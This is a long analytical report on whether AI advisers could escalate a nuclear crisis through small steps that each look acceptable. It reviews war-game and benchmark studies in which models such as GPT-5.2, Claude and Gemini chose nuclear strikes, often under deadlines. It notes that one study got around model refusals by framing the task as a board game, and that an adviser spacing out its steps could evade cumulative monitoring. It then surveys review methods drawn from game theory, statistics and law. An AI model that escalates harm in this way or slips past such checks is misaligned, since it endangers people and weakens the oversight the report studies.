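| Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, both by accident |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. This count seems to include two higher levels that are threats to attack cities, so a few of these games may have involved no nuclear explosion. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that the models were "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold.

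The percentages are also shares of games, and a game could include dozens of decisions. Payne lists 28 choices at or above the tactical level that came before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or roughly one in ten.

### What deadlines did

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. The deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. It reached the tactical nuclear level in one of its six games without a deadline, and lost all of those it played against another model. It reached that level in all eight of its games with a deadline and won six of them.

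In one deadline game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all the mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 had ordered the same kind of conventional assault for five turns in a row, and Claude predicted that it would order another. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 was behind. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941, when they faced a deadline because their oil was running out.

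Payne suspects that safety training gives a model a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline can overcome, but cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. In one scenario, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready, and in another that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. The mineral scenario contained no such encouragement to escalate, which suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own.

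### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. No model chose one in any game. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

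The rules of the game suggest a simpler explanation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A concession therefore lost territory, and it did not end the game unless it was a complete surrender. Otherwise, a game ended only when one side won completely, both sides launched a full nuclear war, or time ran out. The scenarios also included warnings that leaders would lose their allies, their standing or their government if they backed down.

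Under these rules, none of the eight concessions offered a way out, so the games can't show that a model would refuse a real one. Without one, these models tended to fight, and usually went nuclear. This somewhat supports the claim's assumption that a cornered rival uses force, at least if language models are a fair guide to how leaders behave. But the rules had cornered both sides before the first move, so neither was cornered by the other's small steps.

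### Climbing and jumping

Claude's game against itself lasted only seven turns. One copy played a rising power and the other an established one.

| Turn | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Both copies stayed below the nuclear level. The established power called its opening "moderate", and the rising power wrote of managing the escalation ladder carefully. |
| 4 | The first nuclear-level move, apparently a signal |
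| 5 | The rising power was close to total defeat. One copy described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then chose several tactical nuclear strikes. |
| 6 | One copy noted that it might be underestimating the risks, then threatened the other's cities. |
| 7 | The rising power threatened cities, while the other threatened only military forces. The rising power won. |

The escalation was gradual at first, but on turn 5 it jumped from nuclear signals to multiple strikes, skipping at least four options in between.

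A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini had a larger jump in escalation. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 moved tactical nuclear weapons forward. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat but ordered a full-scale conventional assault, which Payne nevertheless describes as acting passively. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, it chose multiple nuclear strikes, nine rungs above its previous action, and an accident escalated them to full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort.

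Payne found that the models generally passed through the intermediate rungs of the escalation ladder, but that GPT-5.2 and Gemini could make dramatic jumps under a deadline. In the slowest game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for all 40 turns. One side gradually lost a little territory, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

### Peiris's reading of the games

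*AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by a Cambridge astrophysicist, presents Payne's games as a case of acceptable moves adding up to disaster. Peiris argues that a model's safety rules check whether each action is acceptable, but nothing checks where the actions are leading. According to Peiris, the rules worked as designed in these games and "no move was by itself concerning".

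That is very close to the claim about AI advisers, but the games don't fit it. A nuclear strike on an army is a large step, and any competent reviewer would have stopped both that and Gemini's threat to destroy the other side's population centres. No one was reviewing the moves in these games, but step-by-step review would have caught the worst of them.

The models played leaders whose orders took effect immediately, so the games did not test whether an official would have approved their orders. Peiris mentions a human referee who updated the scenario after each round, but Payne describes a program that calculated the result from the two moves.

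The models also came closer to reviewing the series than Peiris suggests. Each model began every turn by assessing the whole crisis and could see its opponent's last five turns. The copy of Claude that described a dangerous spiral and then ordered nuclear strikes had identified the escalation, and in that respect it resembled Johnson's officials in July 1965 more than the officials who approved the Da Nang landing.

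Some of the article's figures need correcting too:

- Peiris is right about the 21 games, the 329 turns and the absence of concessions.
- Tactical nuclear use "in all but one game" is right only if it means use by at least one side. Claude, which did it most, did so in 12 of its 14 games.
- GPT-5.2 did reach full nuclear war twice, but it chose that neither time. It had picked a final warning in one game and the multiple strikes in the other, and accidents did the rest. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war.
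- Peiris writes that the researchers did not instruct the models to escalate. No general instruction told them to, but the scenario that called for decisive nuclear action comes close.

The games do support Peiris in one respect, because the models often justified a move by comparing it with the opponent's last one. Claude defended moving nuclear weapons forward by saying that this matched the other side's nuclear demonstration, and GPT-5.2 called its multiple strikes "a controlled but decisive matching move". If a step only has to be proportionate to the current situation, and the situation gets worse every turn, then more extreme steps become acceptable every turn. An adviser that reasoned this way about sanctions and naval exercises could escalate a crisis through a series of memoranda that each looked reasonable.

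But Payne's games include little evidence about sanctions and exercises. The five lowest rungs of escalation, numbered 3 to 40, cover diplomatic protests, economic pressure and military exercises. Even without a deadline, GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78, just below a full-scale conventional assault, and the other two models' actions averaged more than 180. Most of the play was well above the level at which an adviser might quietly remove a rival's options for backing down.

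### One model, three tests

Two other 2026 studies used models as advisers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations. The models recommended what a real nuclear-armed state should do, choosing between no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2% of any model's answers.

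In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose rival had no nuclear weapons. In every run, the models read the same history of nine rounds of rising pressure and then recommended the final move. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the task as an academic board game.

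GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

| Study | Role of GPT-5.2 | Situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real state | One question at a time | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader | 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser to an invented state | One decision after nine fixed rounds | All 90 trials |

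The rows count different things, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, it is hard to tell from this table whether GPT-5.2 is cautious or reckless. A defence ministry that tested it with the benchmark and then used it in a dispute with a deadline might be badly surprised.

In Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90% of English trials when its side was losing, and in none when the sides were level or it was ahead. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of trials in English but 17% in Japanese.

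Of the three set-ups, Touchent's is the closest to the position of an adviser at the end of a long series of steps. In every kind of trial, five of the nine models launched most of the time, even when their side was already winning comfortably. But Touchent had written the first nine rounds, so the study tests only the last step, not how a model would have got there.

The benchmark's low rate of nuclear recommendations offers limited reassurance, because the rate is per answer and a government in a long crisis would ask many questions. Suppose a government asks 20 questions, and the most restrained model has an 8% chance of recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use each time. If the answers were independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation would be 81%. The answers would not be independent, since the questions would all concern one crisis, but officials would probably still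 receive a nuclear recommendation at some point.

An official who wanted a tougher recommendation might also get one by repeating the question, and could then show it to a reviewer as genuine AI advice. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and on the escalation questions all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

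The benchmark's main limitation as evidence for the claim about advisers is that each question covers only one situation. The benchmark also leaves out several ways a state might offer its rival a way out of the crisis, such as private messages and conditional negotiation. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Many of the alternatives they proposed, in that sample and in other parts of the benchmark, combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. No human experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether they would have recommended nuclear threats more or less often than the models did.

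### Do models throw good money after bad?

A model might also inherit the human habit of persisting with a failing policy. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested this by running versions of Staw's investment task 6,500 times on a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

When the model decided alone, it gave a failing division less of the new $20 million if it had chosen that division itself ($4.65 million) than if somebody else had ($5.18 million), the reverse of what Staw's students had done. It gave a successful division about $14 million in both cases. Participants in the recent replication of Staw's experiment also favoured successful divisions, but much less strongly.

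In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other. When the original division had done well, support was 5.6% if the vice-president wanted to reinvest and 85.8% if the vice-president wanted to switch. These results are hard to interpret because "support" could mean agreeing with the vice-president's plan or recommending more money for the original division. Neither reading seems likely, because the first implies that the model nearly always advised leaving a successful division, the opposite of what it did when it decided alone, and the second implies that it rarely backed the original division unless the vice-president wanted to leave it.

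Under either meaning, after a failure the model supported a plan to reinvest in none of 500 trials. This is encouraging for advice on policies that are visibly failing. But in the scenario with the AI adviser, the early steps appear to succeed, and the figures for success make no sense.

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about what to do after a failure. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) when the copies were peers, and in 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one decided and the other only advised. If this is right, a government that had several AI systems check each other's advice could make escalation more likely.

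However, an inconsistency in the paper casts doubt on this result. Barkett and colleagues write that if the hierarchy made no difference, each group would have had about 68 cases of escalation. By their own totals, the figure should be about 182, and 68 is the expected number of trials *without* escalation. This may be just a slip in the text. But if someone switched the labels for escalation and no escalation, the peers escalated in less than 1% of trials and the hierarchy in 54%, which would reverse the conclusion. The reported average allocations don't show which explanation is right, because the two groups' averages repeat their escalation rates and don't fit the overall average. The 99.2% escalation rate reported for the peers needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

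The last study had the model play a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The prompt made this result almost inevitable, but it does show that the same model can be sensible or stubborn depending on its persona. A government that told its adviser to act as the loyal architect of a policy would take a risk for no obvious benefit.

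### Simple changes

Prompts might be able to reduce a model's aggression as well as increase it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused the war game from Rivera's study, in which eight copies of one model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

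Elbaum and Panter scored each country's actions for escalation and tried several changes. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, cut the average score by 48%. Asking the model to write down thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. A 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

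The changes took little effort and had large effects, although the study tested only one model, with ten runs of each version. Games with these changes still escalated, but more slowly. With the de-escalation prompt, the escalation score averaged 2.76 over the whole game and was 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 on the last day without any changes.

The score also measures how forceful an action is, regardless of how it affects the rival's choices. Publishing photographs or tightening export rules would score low even if it left the rival no way to back down. An adviser model trained or prompted to keep its score down might favor such measures, and officials would have even less reason to object to any one of them. Asking the model how the rival could still back down would be more useful, but Elbaum and Panter did not try that.

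### Would anyone follow the advice?

Many sceptics think all these games are irrelevant because leaders will not let a machine decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that politicians would neither hand over the most important decision of their lives nor blindly follow advice that contradicted their own judgement, because they are confident in themselves and voters would punish them for doing either. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It argues that the real dangers are arms races, misperception, and weapons that leave leaders less time to think.

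This argument is persuasive about the decision to launch, but it is much weaker against the claim about small steps, in which the adviser never contradicts anyone's judgement. The leader's self-confidence doesn't protect against such steps, because he thinks the policy is his own.

Leo Keay, a researcher on nuclear strategy, objects in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into how real escalation works. Keay gives models doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, and has them play out detailed conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, nuclear use usually comes when one side is about to lose the conventional war in the region, and it tends to stay limited. The conflicts most often end in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Keay also thinks models could help leaders by mapping many possible routes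 through a crisis, which is roughly what a review of the series of recommendations would need.

*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a simulation that provides some evidence on how readily people follow a machine in a nuclear crisis. In the simulation, 113 people faced five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had less than two minutes to study 25 warning indicators and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system, although the researcher had written it. After each of the first four crises, the participants learned whether North Korea had really launched.

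In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

| What people had experienced | Share who struck |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI advice that had failed badly once | 9.1% |

These percentages represent 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the groups were small. Most participants had no relevant expertise. The study also had no group that got the same advice from a human expert, whom people might have followed just as often.

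More than two thirds of the people with a reliable adviser still refused to strike, which gives the sceptics some support. But an unprovoked nuclear attack is about the hardest recommendation to accept, and people would presumably defer more easily over a sanction or a naval exercise. It matters more for the claim about incremental escalation that people stopped trusting the system after seeing it go badly wrong once. An adviser that was slowly cornering a rival would give them no such warning, because every step would seem to have worked, and they would trust it most just before the last step.

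### The missing experiment

None of these studies has a model advise people over many steps while someone tracks the rival's ways out of the crisis. Payne's study ran for many steps without human reviewers. The thesis included reviewers, but only one of its steps mattered. Touchent's study and the benchmark had advisers, but their recommendations did not create the sequence of steps. Jensen and colleagues call for studies in which people and models interact over several turns, though they do not suggest counting the rival's ways out.

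Researchers could adapt the test for human reviewers to an AI adviser by having a model write the recommendations and a second group of people play the rival's government. After every step, this group would privately list the ways out of the crisis it still had. The researchers would score the model on the number of options listed and record whether the rival eventually used force.

The most important comparison is with a human adviser who has the same information. People cornered Japan in 1941 without AI advice, so a game in which an AI adviser corners a rival would not by itself show that the AI was to blame. Asking the model at intervals to list the rival's remaining ways out of the crisis would also help. If it could not list them, its advice would probably be drifting toward escalation. If it listed them accurately but kept recommending measures that removed them, that would be more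 worrying for officials, though it would not by itself prove that the model intended the result.

Payne has published the code for the 21 games, and researchers could adapt it if they changed the rules so that a concession could end a crisis. Finding people to play would be harder. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on everything the study measured, and those games needed no human players. A few dozen games of 20 decisions each would take experienced officials on both sides a great deal of time, which may be why researchers have mostly let the models play each other.

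## Ways to judge a series of steps as a whole

Game theorists have proved that reviewing one step at a time can find the best course of action, provided the reviewer values each step correctly. Engineers and lawyers also have methods for dealing with small steps that add up, some of them decades old.

### When checking single steps is enough

The proof concerns the one-shot deviation principle from game theory, where a strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation that could arise. Game theorists test a strategy by changing one decision, following the original strategy afterwards, and checking whether the result improves. If no single change improves the strategy, no combination of changes will either. Game Theory 101's *The One-Shot Deviation Principle* gives the example of a game with 16 yes-or-no decisions, which requires 16 checks, while comparing the strategy with every alternative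 would require 65,535.

Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the idea to a 1965 paper by David Blackwell and proves it for a single decision-maker, working backwards from the last change. Suppose that no single change improves the plan, but that changing five decisions together would. After the fifth change everything follows the original plan, so at that point the fifth is a single change, and the decision-maker can undo it and lose nothing. The fourth is then the last change and can be undone for the same reason, followed by the third and the second. Only the first change is left, and it can't improve the plan by itself, so the five together can't have improved it either.

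One of the two necessary conditions is consistency. If a decision-maker considers one course at least as good as another at the start, they must still consider it at least as good when they reach the point where the two diverge. A government whose aims change along the way breaks this condition. Its officials might at first prefer withdrawal to a long war, then prefer the long war once they have sent troops.

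The other condition is that events in the very distant future make little difference. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, requires the same of games with several players. Without this condition, the principle can fail. For example, if a prize goes only to someone who refuses a biscuit every day for ever, a person who plans to eat the biscuit each day gains nothing by refusing once, or a thousand times, and would gain only by never eating one. A dispute with a limited number of steps doesn't have this problem.

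Under the principle, each check compares the whole future that follows from a decision with the one that follows from its alternative. The principle therefore does not support step-by-step review as officials usually practise it. A reviewer who sees only the measure and the current situation leaves out most of what follows, as the bidders in the dollar auction did when they ignored each other's replies. But a reviewer does not need the full history of a dispute, so long as the description of the present includes everything that affects the future.

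### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering up to five measures against a rival. Each measure brings a gain of 1, and a war would bring a loss of 100. The total chance of war rises slowly at first and then quickly as the government takes more measures.

| Measures taken | Total chance of war | Added by the latest measure | Gain minus expected loss, latest measure | Gain minus expected loss, all measures |
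|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 points | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.4 points | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.5 points | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 8% | 6 points | −5 | −4 |
| 5 | 30% | 22 points | −21 | −25 |

One reviewer refuses any measure that adds ten percentage points or more to the chance of war. This reviewer approves the first four measures, for a gain of 4 and an expected loss of 8. A second reviewer weighs each measure's added risk against its gain and stops after two, which is the best result in the table. Both reviewers judge the measures one at a time, but the first goes wrong by using a fixed limit unrelated to what the measures are worth.

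Now suppose that the second measure is a public promise to an ally, and that keeping it will require the third and fourth. Together, the three measures bring a gain of 3 and add 7.9 points to the chance of war, for a net loss of 4.9. The government should therefore stop after the first measure, even though a reviewer who considered the second measure alone would approve it for the net gain of 0.6 shown in the table.

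In practice, a measure usually makes the next one more likely but not certain. With these figures, the second measure is worth taking only if its chance of leading to the third and fourth is below about 11%. General Taylor made such a forecast before the landing at Da Nang, but did not count it against sending the first battalion.

The careful reviewer also has to consider who will make the next decision. If a colleague who uses the ten-point rule takes over after the first measure, they will approve the second, third and fourth. The first measure then leads to a net loss of 4, so the careful reviewer should refuse it, even though it adds only a tenth of a point to the chance of war. Officials are in the same position if their adviser will keep recommending pressure and their successors will probably keep approving it.

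### When nobody knows the odds

No government has odds like these for a real crisis. A reviewer who is unsure can still apply the principle, since Ray's version weights uncertain outcomes by their probabilities, but the answer will only be as reliable as the estimates.

Suppose the careful reviewer underestimates every added risk by half. The third measure then seems to add only 0.75 points, so he approves it and stops there, half a unit below the best result. If he underestimates by a factor of seven, he also approves the fourth and ends up where the ten-point rule would have taken him. He could easily make an error that large, because a few steps without incident provide little evidence about the risk.

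Errors can do harm even when they lean towards caution. Suppose his estimate for the third measure is equally likely to be half the true figure or double it. He will approve the measure half the time. When he refuses, the adviser can return the next week with a slightly different version, which he estimates afresh. After four attempts, there is a 94% chance that he has approved one, even though his estimates are too high on average. An approval is also harder to reverse than a refusal, because officials usually can't take back a measure once the rival has seen it.

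The problem is worse still if the reviewer's documents don't show how far the series has gone. If he can't tell the first three measures apart, their average added risk is about 0.67 points, so he should approve all three, including the third, which isn't worth taking. If the fourth might also be among them, the average rises to 2 points, and he should refuse them all, including the two worth taking.

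Assuming the worst would avoid some of these errors, but it can also rule out steps worth taking. A reviewer who multiplied every risk in the table by ten would find that even the first measure's benefits only matched its risks. A Western government that reasoned this way in 2022 would probably have sent Ukraine very little.

### Running totals

Factories have a simpler version of the problem. A machine that fills bottles may begin to overfill each one so slightly that no single bottle looks wrong. The usual safeguard is a Shewhart chart, on which an inspector plots each measurement and investigates any that falls more than three standard deviations from the target. (A standard deviation measures how much the bottles normally vary.) JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, explains that a Shewhart chart uses only the current measurement, while a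 cumulative-sum chart also uses the earlier ones.

A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total. If *x* is the latest measurement, in standard deviations above the target, the inspector calculates:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *x* − *k*)

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up, and the inspector investigates when the total passes a limit *h*. Common choices are 0.5 for *k* and 5 for *h*. Suppose eight bottles in a row measure 1.2, 0.8, 1.6, 0.9, 1.4, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.0 standard deviations too full. None comes near the limit of three, so the Shewhart chart gives no alarm. The running total climbs to 0.7, 1.0, 2.1, 2.5, 3.4, 4.0, 5.0 and 5.5, so the inspector stops the machine at the eighth bottle.

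Engineers compare charts by their average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm. The figures below assume independent, normally distributed measurements and a second running total for underfilled bottles.

| Shift from the target | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | about 465 |
| Half a standard deviation | 155 | 38 |
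| One standard deviation | 44 | about 10 |
| Three standard deviations | 2 | between 2 and 3 |

The 370 is the standard value. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* derives it from the chance that a normal measurement falls outside the limits. The running total catches a small, steady shift about four times as fast as single checks, with slightly fewer false alarms. Single checks are a little better at catching a large, sudden shift.

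This method works poorly for a diplomatic crisis. An inspector can measure hundreds of bottles, but the invented dispute between A and B had only four steps. Detecting even a shift of one standard deviation takes about ten observations, so B would have run out of ways to back down before the alarm. There is also no agreed unit of escalation. A government would have to decide how many points a sanction is worth compared with a naval exercise, and an official who wanted a step approved could argue for a low score. Finally, two hostile states have no normal level of pressure from which to measure a shift.

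The formula also subtracts *k* from the total each quiet week until the total returns to zero, so an adviser that spaced its recommendations widely enough would never trigger the alarm. Returning to zero makes sense for a machine that has gone back to filling bottles properly, but a closed exit does not reopen because a month has passed without a new measure. A government that wanted a running total would do better to count the exits left, which it can do without scoring any of its own measures.

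### Small projects in environmental law

American environmental law offers nearly fifty years of experience with a rule about small steps. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but not to choose the least harmful option. Filling in one acre of marsh hardly affects a bay, so an agency that considers each permit by itself can approve the loss of the whole marsh. The ecologist William Odum called this "the tyranny of small decisions".

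In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, told agencies to consider the combined effects of separate actions. Its rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Cumulative impact* (2010), covered the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out. The rule expressly included "individually minor but collectively significant actions", which brought it closer than most official texts to requiring review of a whole series.

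Agencies were slow to comply. *Cumulative Impact Assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2007) examined 25 decisions that the federal appeals court for the western states made over ten years. Challengers who said that an agency had not properly studied cumulative impacts won 60% of the cases, including eight of the 11 most recent. Often the agency had not analysed cumulative impacts. In other cases it had left out obvious neighbouring projects or simply asserted that there would be no cumulative impact. People mostly sue when they think they can win, so these figures don't show how agencies behaved in general.

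Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States*, examined the Bureau of Land Management's reviews of projects in Alaska and Colorado, covering ordinary decisions as well as disputed ones. The reviews frequently considered cumulative effects but rarely explained the methods or how far the analysis extended. The bureau's studies of broader plans, on which the individual reviews relied, included these details more often. Officials may find it easier to consider a series of steps when approving a programme than when deciding on a single permit.

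The rule has since disappeared, returned and disappeared again.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The Council repeals the definition of cumulative impact |
| April 2022 | The Council restores it under a new president |
| May 2024 | The Council keeps it in a wider revision |
| February 2025 | The Council issues an interim rule removing all its NEPA regulations from 11 April |
| May 2025 | The Supreme Court narrows what agencies have to study |
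| January 2026 | The Council makes the removal final |

Under the 2020 version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), agencies were also generally supposed to ignore effects at the end of a long causal chain. In an escalating dispute, that rule would exclude most of what matters. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) gives a legal reason for the final removal. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order that the Council relied on for its power to bind other agencies, and the Council concluded that it had no such power without the order.

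The Supreme Court case Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County concerned a proposed railway to carry oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the regulator for not studying the additional drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. Kranz and Perls (2025) report in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that the justices ruled 8–0 that agencies need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, or outside their control, and that courts should largely defer to the agencies. *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), guidance from the Council's chairman, allows agencies to study separate projects if they think it would help, provided they explain where they set the limits of their analysis.

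*After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) argues that agencies used to avoid a full review by dividing a project into pieces, and can now do so by citing the limits of their authority. A government in a confrontation already divides authority among its departments. One imposes sanctions, another sends ships and a third approves arms sales. If each considered only the effects it controlled, all of them could follow the rules and still close off the rival's last way out of the confrontation. In 1941, one American office licensed oil for Japan while another withheld the money to pay for it.

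The Court narrowed the reviews because it thought that agencies afraid of lawsuits had been writing increasingly long studies that took more and more time. Almost everything is connected to something else, so a reviewer who has to consider all of it will never finish. In a crisis, a government that takes too long to decide may also miss a chance to get out.

Challengers can still sometimes win. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed 44 court decisions that applied the ruling and found that agencies won more than 80% of them. Cumulative impacts remained one of the agencies' weaker points, and they lost cases in which they had ignored an obviously adjacent project or skipped the analysis. But the agency reviews in those cases mostly followed the old procedures, and the new procedures generally don't require a separate study of cumulative effects.

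The 1978 rule worked best as a way for outsiders to sue agencies that left the analysis out. It was less effective at making officials do the analysis well. A rule for disputes between nuclear powers would lack even the first advantage, because the recommendations would be secret and nobody outside the government could sue.

### Separate steps in tax law

American courts have had more lasting success against taxpayers who split one deal into several. Under the *step-transaction doctrine*, which grew out of cases in the 1930s, judges can treat formally separate steps as one transaction for tax purposes. Suppose a mother can give any one person a certain sum each year without gift tax. She gives that amount to her son and the same amount to each of ten friends, who pass the money on to him within the week. Each gift is within the limit, but a court would very likely treat them as one large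 gift to the son.

US courts use three tests to decide whether to tax a series of steps as a single transaction. Under the first, the steps count as one if the taxpayer had a binding commitment, at the time of the first step, to take the later ones. In Commissioner v. Gordon (1968), a telephone company had handed over the shares of a new company in two parts, in 1961 and 1963. The Supreme Court refused to treat the 1961 part as the first step of a single transaction because the company had not been bound to hand over the rest. Under the second test, the steps count as one if the taxpayer intended the final result from the outset. Under the third, they count as one if they depended on each other so heavily that one would have been pointless without the rest.

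None of these tests would catch an adviser whose recommendations drifted towards a crisis without a plan. Nobody would have committed the government to the later steps or intended the outcome, and the steps would not depend on each other, because each has a sound reason of its own. The test of intention would apply to an adviser that had planned the series, if anyone could prove the plan. Courts look for a scheme behind the steps, but officials in a nuclear dispute need to know how the steps affect the rival even if there is no scheme.

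The doctrine has lasted because it deters schemes that taxpayers would otherwise have little to lose by trying. It is also unpredictable, since judges have no settled rule for choosing among the tests and can reach different results on similar facts. A tax authority can tolerate this because it examines the whole series after the last step, with the documents in hand, and can collect the money late and with interest. But a government whose measures could lead to war has to decide which of them belong together before the war starts.

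### Adding up attacks

The United Nations Charter allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and the International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A hostile neighbour could therefore stage many small raids, each below that level. In international law, the *accumulation-of-events* argument holds that the victim may count the raids together and respond as if to a single armed attack.

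The International Court of Justice has considered several times whether a series of incidents can together amount to an armed attack, but it has never decided a case on that basis. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), it said it knew too little about some border incursions by Nicaragua to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. In 2003 it ruled on American strikes against Iranian oil platforms in the late 1980s. The United States had described a missile that hit a tanker and a mine that damaged a warship as parts of a longer series of Iranian attacks. The Court found that the incidents did not amount to an armed attack even when taken together. In 2005 it left open whether raids into Uganda could count cumulatively, because Congo was not responsible for them.

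The judges' wording suggests that small attacks might add up in a future case. The Security Council has been less receptive to this idea. In 1964, after a series of raids from Yemen into territory under British protection, British aircraft bombed a fort at Harib. Britain called the bombing defensive, but the Council condemned reprisals and deplored the British action.

Supporters of the argument say that without it the law protects salami tactics. Opponents answer that a state could save up old grievances and present a large, planned attack as defence. Nobody has settled how far back a state may count, or whether its reply may be proportionate to the whole series or only to the latest raid. The argument has therefore done little to restrain anyone, and states still use it over their opponents' objections.

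Adding the steps together would not give state B a legal case for war. Publishing photographs, signing a defence agreement and restricting exports are not uses of force, and no number of them adds up to an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that even supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack. But B's leaders may add up the steps without applying the legal test, and include what A's allies did and what A did years ago under another government. Japan's leaders, for example, went to war in 1941 over restrictions that no court would have called an attack.

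### What a review would need

Environmental reviewers lacked a clear limit on what to study, and tax judges need evidence of a plan. Listing the rival's exits would help a government with both problems, because the list limits the review to one subject and officials can check it without knowing anyone's intentions. The list also provides much of the information needed to apply the one-shot deviation principle, because the remaining exits largely determine what can happen next. In the invented dispute, A's officials could have used this list when they considered whether to approve the export restriction.

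| B's exit | State | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw quietly | Closed by the photographs | A could agree to call the withdrawal routine |
| Accept the neighbour's mediation | Closed by the defence agreement | The two sides could choose another mediator |
| Trade a concession for an end to sanctions | Closed by the new law | The legislature could allow a waiver |
| Wait | Open | The proposed restriction would close it |

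An official with this list could refuse the restriction, or insist on first reopening one of the other exits and telling B about it. Officials should base the list on what B's own leaders would accept, and take account of delays and unanswered applications as well as formal measures. They should review it on fixed dates, even if no one has called a measure escalatory.

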